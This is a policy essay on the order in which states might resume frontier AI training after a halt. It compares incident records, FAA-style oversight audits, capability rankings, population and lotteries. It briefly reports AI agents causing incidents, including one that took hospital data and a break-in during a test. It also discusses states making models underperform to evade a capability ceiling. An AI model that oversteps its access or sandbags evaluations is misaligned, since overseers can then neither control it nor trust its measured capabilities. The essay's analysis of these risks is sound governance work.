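METR, an outside investigator, wrote that it knew while working on its report that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. If a harsh report could also make the company's home country lose its place in the order, everyone involved would be under much greater pressure.

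Compulsory reporting would help, depending on when the deadlines start. The EU's code of practice gives AI developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that these deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the problem. A company that discovers a June incident in September is therefore on time if it reports within days of the discovery. The reports go to regulators, not the public, and the wiki posts don't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

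A better rule for a halt would be to send every report to the technical body, which would ignore incidents that a state reported promptly and count those it reported late or that outsiders found first. C's 18 published incidents would then do little to hurt its ranking, while D's could suffer from the 58 incidents it had kept quiet or missed. Under this rule, though, the technical body would be measuring oversight more than accidents.

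### What a clean record can prove

The technical body might instead count only incidents too serious to hide, but it would then have too few to rank states reliably.

Suppose serious incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate of r a year. The probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

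e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate.

| Years without a serious incident | Highest yearly rate the record leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.1 |

Two years without a serious incident cannot rule out a rate of 1.5 a year. A state that averaged one serious incident every two years would have a 37% chance of having none in that time. Showing that its rate was below one a decade would take 30 years without a serious incident, which is longer than most people would want a halt to last.

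Comparing two states is harder still. If they run the same risk and have one serious incident between them, each is equally likely to be the one with the clean record. Pooling states gives more evidence. Six states with two clean years each provide twelve state-years, which lowers the upper bound on each state's rate to 0.25 incidents a year. But that calculation assumes that all six have the same rate, so it can't justify putting one ahead of another. It might help the parties decide whether any state should restart.

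Assuming a constant rate is also generous, because models change quickly and a halt stops much of the activity that caused trouble in 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and the agent that took the hospital data was an internal model. Under a halt, developers would have no new frontier models to train or test, so their agents would cause fewer incidents regardless of how competent the developers were. A state that went five years without an incident while its developers were idle would have shown almost nothing about how safely they could train frontier models.

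Finke has the same doubt about making an incident-free period a condition for relaxing the limits, though he would treat harm from existing systems as a reason not to relax them. He suggests that the liability system could quantify the damage, but warns that it may be unclear whether to blame the AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents for 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. More than half of the incidents may therefore reflect crime as much as careless development.

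Finke's high grade for this condition's verifiability looks optimistic after a summer in which OpenAI took months to find some of its own incidents. His worry about staged incidents becomes more serious when safety records determine which states resume first. Someone who stages an incident to block a general restart also delays their own country. But if restarts are ordered by incidents, a government could provoke a rival's model into causing harm and move ahead of that rival, and it would lose nothing unless investigators traced the provocation.

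### How aviation regulators rate other governments

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges other countries' aviation safety without ranking them by their crashes. Under a programme that began in 1992, it assesses whether a foreign government can make its airlines meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It does not rate the individual airlines. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight elements that assessors examine, from a country's aviation law to how it resolves safety concerns.

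The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) sets out the procedure for rating a country Category 1 if it meets the standards or Category 2 if it doesn't. The foreign authority fills in a checklist before the assessment. Afterward, the FAA gives it any findings and lets it submit evidence that it has corrected them. Both sides then review each finding and sign a record of whether it is open or closed. If the country still falls short, the FAA supplies a plan for correcting the problems, and the country can later ask for a reassessment.

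The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities examined. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA takes as evidence that the programme works. The FAA has removed inactive countries from the list, so the two figures don't cover the same group, but the improvement is still large.

A safety downgrade restricts a country's airlines without grounding them. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). The president of Delta Air Lines insisted that "this is not about Aeromexico" and blamed the Mexican regulator's procedures, according to AIN's *FAA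 Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021).

Mexico took nearly 28 months to regain its top safety rating. A year into the downgrade, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*, FAA specialists found that the original problems had been fixed but raised concerns about legislation, budgets, hiring and some inspection systems. Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) calculated that Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in early 2023. Those airlines lost business because of their government's failings, which gave them a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator. Their American competitors presumably picked up much of that business, and an American agency issued the rating. Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil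 aviation* adds that the FAA never detailed the deficiencies. A state that lost its place in an order of resumption would be very unlikely to accept an unexplained decision from a rival's regulator.

India's case shows what assessors look for. Huttler, Mullick and colleagues, lawyers who advised on the consequences, trace it to 2009, when the FAA found that India had too few qualified inspectors. India narrowly avoided a downgrade by announcing plans to recruit many more. But several posts stayed empty, and India's regulator filled the gap with inspectors on loan from the airlines, which raised doubts about their objectivity. The FAA returned twice in late 2013 and downgraded India on 31 January 2014. United and American ended their code-sharing agreements with the Indian airline Jet Airways, and Air India had to delay putting new Boeing aircraft on its American routes.

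India regained Category 1 on 8 April 2015 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India*, 2015). This took 14 months, which was about half as long as Mexico needed and fast compared with earlier cases. Huttler and colleagues note that Israel needed four years and that Indonesia and the Philippines were still waiting after more than five.

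### What an audit of AI oversight would examine

The eight elements carry over to AI fairly well. An auditor could ask roughly these questions.

| Element in the FAA's assessment | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Primary legislation | Can the authority lawfully enter a data centre, demand records and stop a training run? |
| Operating regulations | Do binding rules cover the isolation of agents during tests, and the reporting of incidents? |
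| The state's oversight system | Does the authority have its own budget, and independence from the ministry that promotes the industry? |
| Qualified staff | How many full-time experts does it employ, and how many does it borrow from developers? |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | Can its staff run the developers' models themselves? |
| Licensing and approval | Has it ever refused or delayed a run? |
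| Surveillance | Does it find problems before companies report them? |
| Resolving safety concerns | How long do companies take to fix a problem, and does anyone check? |

Several of these questions have numerical answers. The time the authority takes to learn of an incident would be a good measure, because disclosing more improves the score. The Medicare breach, at about three months, would score badly. Auditors could also choose a few past incidents and check whether the authority could investigate them properly. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. The evaluators now working inside some American companies are there by invitation, so the United States would get little credit for them as government oversight.

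Comparisons between states are possible in 2026, but the easiest ones cover only the top two rows of the table. The EU has reporting deadlines, while OpenAI's disclosure scheme in the United States is voluntary. California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation after the July break-in, so auditors would have to decide which American authorities they were rating. Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether its laws were fit for purpose. Comparing rules like these would not reveal what went wrong in India, where the authority had announced the posts and left them unfilled.

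Aviation also had agreed international standards before anyone rated a government against them. The parties to a halt would have to write theirs first.

The halt would make the audit harder because there would be no frontier training to oversee. The FAA treats a country's rating as unreliable after two years without active dealings with its aviation authority. By that standard, a good oversight record from before a five-year halt would be out of date when the halt ended. Auditors could still examine how an authority handled smaller permitted runs and incidents involving existing models. The FAA also won't assess an unrated country until one of its airlines applies to fly to the United States or share codes with an American airline. Auditors could similarly wait to assess a state with no frontier developer until a company applied to train there.

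Even a thorough audit would come closer to sorting states into pass and fail than to ranking them. The FAA puts nine in ten of the countries it rates in the same category, so its ratings don't show which of them is safest, and the agency has never needed to know. States that passed an AI audit could form the first cohort. A state that failed could keep its existing ceiling, much as Mexican airlines kept their routes, and move up once it had corrected the problems the audit found.

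## Ordering by capability: leading states first or trailing states first

An audit of safety oversight would probably leave many states tied, while a ranking by capability would leave fewer ties near the top. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, it finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, and other countries are further back.

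If states resume training in order of capability, the leading states could restart first and stay ahead, or the trailing states could restart first and catch up.

### The case for leaders first

A leading state gives up the most in a halt and is the hardest to keep in it. Finke assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's chips, so little beyond its reputation would keep a great power in the agreement. He also expects a state's interests to depend heavily on the size of the capability gap when it signs. An American government that expected to lose its lead during the restart could refuse to sign, or sign and later withdraw. Finke chose a four-month notice period so that the signatories could keep their lead over an outsider that had suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up.

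China's consent matters almost as much. The MIRI team estimates that a Chinese company could catch up with a stalled American industry in about six months, so the United States would not keep up a halt for long without China. "Leaders first" is therefore a workable bargain only if the first cohort includes both countries. The order then matters mainly to the states behind them, which have less to bargain with, apart from the few that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them.

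Many of the people who know most about AI safety also work in the leading states, and companies there own the models these people want to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act on their own. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

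That is a good reason to give safety researchers plenty of access to the best existing models, but a weaker reason to let the leaders train bigger ones, because a halt leaves existing models in use. The argument gets stronger late in a long halt, when researchers may have learned most of what they can from the old models and need to test whether their methods work on a more capable one. Some team has to run that test first, and an experienced one would be the natural choice.

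### Democracies before authoritarian states

Another reason some people give for putting the United States first is that it is a democracy. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic made the same argument in May 2026, writing that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power.

Amodei's September plan puts coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. Amodei was writing about slowing down, not restarting, and he says the steps need not happen strictly in order. But his reasoning is easy to apply to a restart, where democracies would resume under shared rules and authoritarian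 states would follow once outsiders could check them.

Putting democracies first would produce a different order from ranking states by capability. In April 2026 the French company Mistral released a model that scores 142.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the Chinese company Moonshot released one that scores 151. China would therefore restart before France if the leading states went first, but after it if democracies did. The parties would also have to agree on which of them are democracies, which no technical body could decide for them.

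The democracies' lead in computing power also weakens their claim to go first. If export controls keep China short of chips, American companies will have the advantage even if everyone restarts on the same day. Amodei himself wants the United States to keep those controls while it talks to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's position as saying that there are other ways to restrain China and that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he agrees. A country with that advantage can probably also accept restarting at the same time as others.

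The AI Futures Project replied to Amodei on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. He thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He argues that it should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. In his view, the United States should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, and should then proceed as slowly as it can without losing.

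Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei hopes for one or two extra years, but even one year is longer than a seven-month lead over China, so by his own estimate the United States would also need to slow China down, by agreement or by other means. If Lifland is right, the United States needs China to sign an agreement, and China is unlikely to sign one that guarantees it second place.

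### The case for trailing states first

Suppose state A's best model scores 160 and state B's scores 152. B can train for months without surpassing A's model. By the time B's model reaches 160, people will have spent the whole halt using and testing A's model, so they will know roughly what a model at that level can do and how it tends to go wrong. If A restarts first, its first successful run will produce a model more capable than any that people have tested.

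This is a strong argument for anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI, but it is incomplete. B's developers might make mistakes that A's learned to avoid, and two models with the same score can behave very differently.

Letting others catch up would also leave power less concentrated. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, with "a few giant armies of supergeniuses" under the control of a few chief executives or one president. Plan A is meant to prevent this. Under Plan A, trailing states catch up because the leaders hold back and publish their research, not because trailing states restart earlier. By the time the world pauses again in the mid-2030s, companies in several countries have reached the same level and AI has become a commodity.

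The drawback is that each state that catches up becomes another place from which dangerous capabilities can spread. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model that the company was about to release for anyone to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. In 41 tests involving weaknesses in browser software, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so about 20 times.

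Kimi K3 still completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. If a trailing state's developers closed the remaining gap with similar safeguards and then published the weights, anyone with enough chips could use the resulting model. Trailing states should therefore have a right to catch up only if outsiders have tested their developers' safeguards and the developers do not publish the weights of models near the frontier.

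Published research can also spread dangerous methods. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader argued that open research might reveal a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. He proposed confining advanced work to researchers with security clearances and stationing Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know of any such method and could each use it in secret. A defender of the plan replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments would accept them. The objection to open research is serious for Plan A, but it has less force against a catch-up period in which trailing states train their own models, because nobody has to publish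 anything.

### How long catching up would take

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Finke's seven-month American lead over China is worth about 8 points:

7 ÷ 12 × 14 ≈ 8.

If the follower improves faster than the leader, the gap closes after

months = 12 × gap in points ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace),

with both paces in points a year.

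| Who trains | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | What happens to the 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower only | 0 | 14 | Closes in about 7 months |
| Follower only, at half pace | 0 | 7 | Closes in about 14 months |
| Follower only, at double pace | 0 | 28 | Closes in about 3½ months |
| Both, with the leader at half pace | 7 | 14 | Closes in about 14 months |
| Both at full pace | 14 | 14 | Stays at 8 points |
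| Leader only, for six months | 14 | 0 | Grows to 15 points |

Finke's figure of seven months comes from Epoch and is the average of a gap that has ranged from four to fourteen months. The gap was smaller in the summer of 2026. In scores that Epoch collected at the start of September, the best American model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 157.3, a difference that corresponds to between four and five months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports a similar estimate from Mozilla.

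American companies then released several new models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, lists three from September and another from October, and describes a gloomy two months for Chinese developers. Moonshot responded in late October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, expected it to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the firm's index from 12 points to 3. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the same model 11 to 12 points behind. American developers had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis may also have revised its index.

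Seven months is still a reasonable planning figure, but the gap at the start of a halt would depend a good deal on the date. Negotiators on both sides would know that a halt beginning the week after a major American release would lock in a larger lead than one beginning the week after a major Chinese release.

It is also unclear how fast a follower could move alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in America would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models whose output they could use to train their own (distillation), and worse algorithms and models to steal. This suggests that a follower would gain less than 14 points a year.

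It might not, because a follower that only wants to reach the leader's present level can already learn from the leader's existing models. Chinese progress may also depend less on distillation than American companies suppose. 佘 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after those companies had strengthened their defences, and that Moonshot credits the earlier model's gains to its own design work. Followers could also use existing models to speed up their research. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation.

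Points convert only roughly into months. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) had lagged by an average of 8 points since January, and put the lag at four months, not seven.

With so much uncertainty, basing the leader's restart date on an average would be unwise. The leader could instead wait until the follower's model reached the agreed level, but a follower that stopped just short could then keep it waiting indefinitely, so the agreement would also need a maximum wait. A maximum of fourteen months would allow for a follower working at half the usual pace, and a leader might accept a limit it knew in advance.

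### A common ceiling at the leader's level

The parties could get most of the same effect without naming an order by letting every state resume training on the same day, but only up to the level of the best model that existed when the halt began. Every state would have the same right to train, but only the trailing states could use it to become more capable. State A, at 160, already has such a model and could not go further. State B, at 152, could gain 8 points, which takes about seven months at the usual pace. State E, at 143, could gain 17 points, which takes about fifteen months.

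A leader would find this much easier to accept than a rule that made it wait. Its companies could train new models as long as they stayed below the ceiling, perhaps replacing an old model with a cheaper or safer one of similar ability, and their engineers would stay in practice. Under a strict trailing-first order, B might finish catching up with its teams fully active while A's had been idle for more than a year. A would then reasonably fear that B would overtake it as soon as both could train more capable models.

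The equivalence holds only if the ceiling limits capability. With a common limit on training compute, say 10^25 FLOP, the state with the best algorithms and data would get the best model. A could then go past 160 and stay ahead.

Developers don't know a model's score until they have trained it, and even then they know it only roughly. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to five and a half months of progress and nearly as long as the American lead. If a model scored slightly above the ceiling, it might have exceeded the limit, or the measurement might just be imprecise. The technical body could tell developers to aim a few points below the ceiling and require them to lock away any model that clearly overshot it, but trailing states would then recover only part of the gap.

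The parties would also have to decide when to raise the ceiling. If they raised it when B reached it, two states would share the frontier and E would still be 8 or 9 points behind. If they waited for E, A would gain nothing for more than a year. Plan A, in which the two governments raise a capability ceiling together, in effect doesn't wait for the last state. That seems about right, given how many states might never build a frontier model.

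### Measuring who is ahead

Both orderings and the common ceiling require someone to measure capability in a way that rivals accept, which would be difficult, as tests of one Chinese model show. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind.

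CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has an even chance of solving the task. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so the American model's odds on any given task were about twelve times as high.

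The two models scored nearly the same on several well-known public tests. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model got 97% right and GPT-5.5 got 100%. The gap was much larger on private tests, such as a programming test built by CAISI, where DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate the more convincing of the two, although a Chinese negotiator could object that an American agency picked them.

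Other researchers found the same pattern in *How far behind are open models?* (2026), which compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers can train towards them, either deliberately or because the questions end up in their training data.

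The gap also depends on the skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, with American ones. GLM-5.2 was about level with a model released 4.3 months earlier on narrow hacking tasks, but on long operations that chain many such tasks together, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. A state that was second overall might be third in the skill that worried the others most, so the parties would have to agree on which skills counted before they could rank the states.

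News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is little help here. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. The 5 points between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on Epoch's index also come to about 3%, but they represent more than four months of work. That percentage means very little because the index has no natural zero.

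Training compute would be easier for inspectors to count, but it is a poor guide to capability because, as Finke notes, better data and algorithms also improve models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used about 3.5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1. Both models came out in early 2025 and have almost the same score. A ranking by compute could therefore put states in the wrong order even if every figure were correct. Outsiders also often lack reliable figures. Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculative and has none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

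Companies also keep their newest models private at first, so a state's best public model may not be its best model. Lifland and Halstead's team propose combining a general index such as Epoch's with private tests, and letting outside evaluators run the tests on unreleased models. They wrote the proposal for American regulation, and applying it between rival states would require the kind of access that governments would find hardest to grant.

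Each rule would also give states a reason to misreport what they have.

| Rule | Profitable lie | How a state might tell it | Could outsiders catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders first | "We are more capable than we are" | Train for public tests and publish only the flattering results | Usually, by testing the model on private questions |
| Trailing states first | "We are less capable than we are" | Hide the best model, or make it underperform | Only with access inside the company |
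| Common ceiling | "We have not reached the ceiling yet" | Hide the best model, or make it underperform | Only with access inside the company |

Evaluators can detect exaggeration more easily than understatement. A state that exaggerates has to produce a model that performs as claimed, which evaluators can check in a few weeks. Understating ability only takes a bad result, and evaluators can't easily tell a weak model from a strong one performing below its ability. They also can't test a model they don't know exists. METR has also warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

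This is probably the biggest practical weakness of letting trailing states go first, and a common ceiling has it too. The technical body could reduce the problem by setting the ceiling at the level of one model that outsiders had already tested, so that no state could move it by hiding or exaggerating anything. The body would still need evaluators inside every company that was training, to find out when a trailing state had actually caught up.

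## Ordering by population or by lottery

Ordering states by population would remove most of the chances to cheat that come with a ranking by capability, because a state's large population is harder to hide than its best model. A well-run lottery would remove the rest. Much of the appeal of both methods is that they ignore a state's models, inspectors and safety record, since governments disagree about how to measure those things and can influence the results.

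### One person, one claim

The argument for ordering states by population is that people have equal claims to the benefits of frontier training. If training leads to better medicines or cheaper services, someone in Lagos has as good a claim to them as someone in Paris, so a state with more people has a stronger claim to resume early.

This can be put as a sum. Suppose states restart one at a time, T years apart, and the state in place k has N_k people. The total waiting, in person-years, is

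T × (0 × N₁ + 1 × N₂ + 2 × N₃ + …).

Ranking states from most to least populous minimizes the total time people spend waiting, because swapping a smaller state with a larger one directly behind it always lowers that total. If India and France had to restart a year apart, 1.46 billion people would wait the extra year with France first, and 67 million with India first.

INED's *Projections by countries*, a table from France's national demographic institute, reproduces the United Nations' projections for 2025. They give this order:

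| Place | State | People (millions) | Share of world population | Developers near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | India | 1,464 | 17.8% | No |
| 2 | China | 1,416 | 17.2% | Yes |
| 3 | United States | 347 | 4.2% | Yes |
| 4 | Indonesia | 286 | 3.5% | No |
| 5 | Pakistan | 255 | 3.1% | No |
| 6 | Nigeria | 238 | 2.9% | No |
| 7 | Brazil | 213 | 2.6% | No |
| 8 | Bangladesh | 176 | 2.1% | No |
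| 9 | Russia | 144 | 1.7% | No |
| 10 | Ethiopia | 135 | 1.6% | No |

The top three are unchanged in rounded 2026 figures from JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. The order would shift over a long halt, since the UN expects Pakistan and Nigeria to overtake Indonesia by 2050. The parties would have to agree in advance which year's figures to use.

These ten states have 57% of the world's people, but only two of them have developers near the frontier. If every state took a turn, at six-month intervals, the United States would wait a year, Japan five and a half years, and France, in 23rd place, eleven years. For most of that time, the state that had most recently gained the right to train would have no frontier developer. The agreement could skip such states, but then the rule would mainly put China ahead of the United States, and Washington would be very unlikely to sign it.

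The sum also counts people as waiting whenever their own state is waiting, which is often wrong because developers sell their models abroad. A new American model could reach users in India on the day of its release, while an early place in the order for India would do little for most Indians until an Indian developer had caught up.

### Three ways to repair it

States could transfer their places. Ethiopia might swap tenth place for France's 23rd and take money in return. A straight swap leaves every other state where it was, and Ethiopia gets money for a right it can't use. But the richest buyers would end up at the front, so ordering by population would only determine which states they paid. Buyers might also offer weapons or debt relief, or apply pressure. Other states would care about the sale too, since a serious competitor would now hold a place that had belonged to a harmless neighbour.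 Banning sales might not be enough, because a foreign company could build a data centre in Indonesia and train there under Indonesia's place.

Neighbouring states could also pool their populations and share a place. During the pandemic PAHO, the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, described a similar option for buying vaccines, in which countries formed regional groups to negotiate with manufacturers. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have 296 million people together and would rank fourth as a pool, just ahead of Indonesia. They could use the place because France has Mistral. Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have 486 million and rank above the United States, but they would still have no frontier developer. Pools therefore do more for small states with developers than for the populous states the rule was meant to help. They would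 also give governments a reason to choose partners for their population.

It would be better to use population to share the benefits than to assign places in the order. Money, computing time and access to models can all be divided, so no state has to wait for another to receive its share. A fund of $82 billion would provide $10 for every person on Earth, with $14.6 billion going to India, $1.35 billion to Ethiopia and $670 million to France. Plan A already includes a similar promise to states without frontier AI.

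However, those states would be giving up a place in exchange for a promise from states that had already restarted, so they would be wise to insist that the payments begin no later than the first restart.

### What happened to COVAX

COVAX, a scheme set up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and share them among countries, shows how such promises can fail. In *Concept for fair access and equitable allocation of COVID-19 health products*, WHO (2020) proposed allocating doses by population first. Each country would initially receive enough for 3% of its people, which in most countries would cover health and social care workers. Deliveries would continue until every country had enough for 20%, roughly the share of people at highest priority. If vaccines were still scarce, countries at greater risk would then receive them faster. WHO would judge risk by how quickly the virus was spreading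 and how well each country's health system was coping.

WHO gave two practical reasons for starting with population. Nobody knew where the pandemic would be worst when vaccines arrived, and with a fixed percentage governments would know in advance what they would get, which might persuade more of them to join. Population determined how many doses a country received, but all countries were supposed to move through the stages together, so COVAX was closer to a benefit-sharing fund than to a queue. If a country wasn't ready, its doses could go to others, and it would catch up later at a faster pace. An order of resumption could treat an unready state in the same way.

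*An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) objected that equal concern for people doesn't require equal shares for countries. Two countries with the same population can suffer very differently from the same disease, and no one would distribute HIV drugs by population instead of by the number of people with HIV. The paper proposed sending early doses wherever each dose would prevent the most years of life lost, and considering poverty and economic damage later.

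COVAX's first delivery, to Ghana in February 2021, illustrates their point. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* compares Ghana, which had 30 million people and 86,000 recorded cases, with Peru, which had 32 million people and 1.4 million cases.

The objection also applies to AI, though need is harder to define for a general technology than for a vaccine. A country with few doctors might gain more from a medical model than a country with many. But it needs an affordable model that works in its own languages, which it can have without training one itself. Need, like population, is therefore a better basis for sharing the benefits of AI than for deciding which states resume training first.

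COVAX's larger problem was that it controlled too few doses. In WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021), the independent experts who checked COVAX's allocations complained that rich countries had largely bypassed it by buying directly from manufacturers, and that manufacturers had not delivered all the doses their contracts with COVAX required. Donated doses often came late, close to expiry or earmarked for particular countries. By December 2021 the experts had approved allocations of 730 million doses, compared with about 8 billion given worldwide, and 98 countries had not yet vaccinated 40% of their people.

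A formula can allocate only what the participants contribute. The United States and China would be in a position like that of the countries that bought vaccines outside COVAX, except that a halt can't work at all if these two countries bypass it.

### Why anyone would draw lots

John Broome's paper "Fairness" (1990) gives an influential defence of lotteries, which Piller reconstructs in *Treating Broome Fairly*. For Broome, someone has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, not merely when giving it to them would do some good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims must be satisfied equally. If two people have equal claims to something only one can have, the only perfectly fair outcome is that neither gets it.

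Wasting the good may be worse than being unfair, though. In that case a lottery is the next best option, because it gives both people the same chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of their claims. Some unfairness remains, because only one of them gets the good after the draw.

This argument supports a lottery for first place only when something prevents the states from restarting together. For example, the technical body may have only enough inspectors to supervise two restarts at a time. If every state can restart safely on the same day, the parties can share first place and have no reason to draw lots.

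Broome's theory also helps explain why a great power might refuse to take part. Piller points out that two competing states might prefer that neither gets a prize, rather than each having a fair chance of winning it, and that on Broome's account fairness gives some support to that preference. The United States and China might each choose a longer halt, in which neither restarts, over an even chance that the other would go first.

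Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *The Luck of the Draw* that lotteries have a "sanitizing effect" because they keep bad reasons out of a decision, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Lotteries also keep out good reasons, so they are appropriate when the harm from the bad reasons would outweigh the benefit of the good ones. There would be many bad reasons for choosing which states resume training first. Governments could reward allies, punish rivals or trade places in the order for votes on other issues.

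Stone also doubts that small differences in merit mean much. In The Irish Times' *Unthinkable*, he asked how sure anyone could be that a college applicant with 415 points was much worse than one with 420, and said that at some point the difference becomes "statistical noise". The same is true of the difference between two states' best models when they score within one point of each other and the margin of error is three points.

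### When some states deserve better odds

Stone would give the good to whoever has the strongest claim and draw lots only when claims are equally strong. Broome would also include those with weaker claims in the draw, but with smaller chances. He argues that someone who is very slightly less needy than another person should not lose every chance of getting the good.

In the simplest weighted draw, each state holds a number of tickets and the technical body pulls out one ticket at a time, ignoring any further tickets from states it has already drawn. If state i has w_i tickets and state j has w_j, then

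chance that i comes before j = w_i ÷ (w_i + w_j).

A lottery with tickets in proportion to population would give the United States a 20% chance of coming before China, and France a 16% chance of coming before the United States. Both chances would be zero under a strict population order, but American negotiators would probably not see much difference between the two methods.

The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible when claims differ greatly in strength. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a little finger, he sees nothing unfair in giving it to the first, and no reason to run even a one-in-a-thousand risk that it goes to the second. Piller agrees about extreme cases and argues that Broome's theory leads to the same conclusion, because letting the weaker claim win would be much more unfair than passing it over. But Piller thinks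 a weighted lottery is a good idea when claims are nearly equal.

A weighted draw is justified when the parties agree that claims differ, agree roughly by how much, and think the weaker claims still deserve a chance. For instance, they might accept double tickets for states that gave up the most computing power during the halt. If they can't agree on the weights, they will argue over tickets using the same bad reasons the lottery was supposed to exclude, and equal chances would be easier to defend.

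Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that a fair chance should count only after people have made the outcome as fair as they can. For a restart, that would mean first shortening the intervals between states' restart dates, so that losing the draw puts a state at less of a disadvantage, and then setting each state's odds in the lottery.

### Setting up the draw

The parties first need a list of eligible states. They should close it before the draw, because a state that joined or left afterwards would change the other states' chances. Including states with no plans to train would only lengthen the queue.

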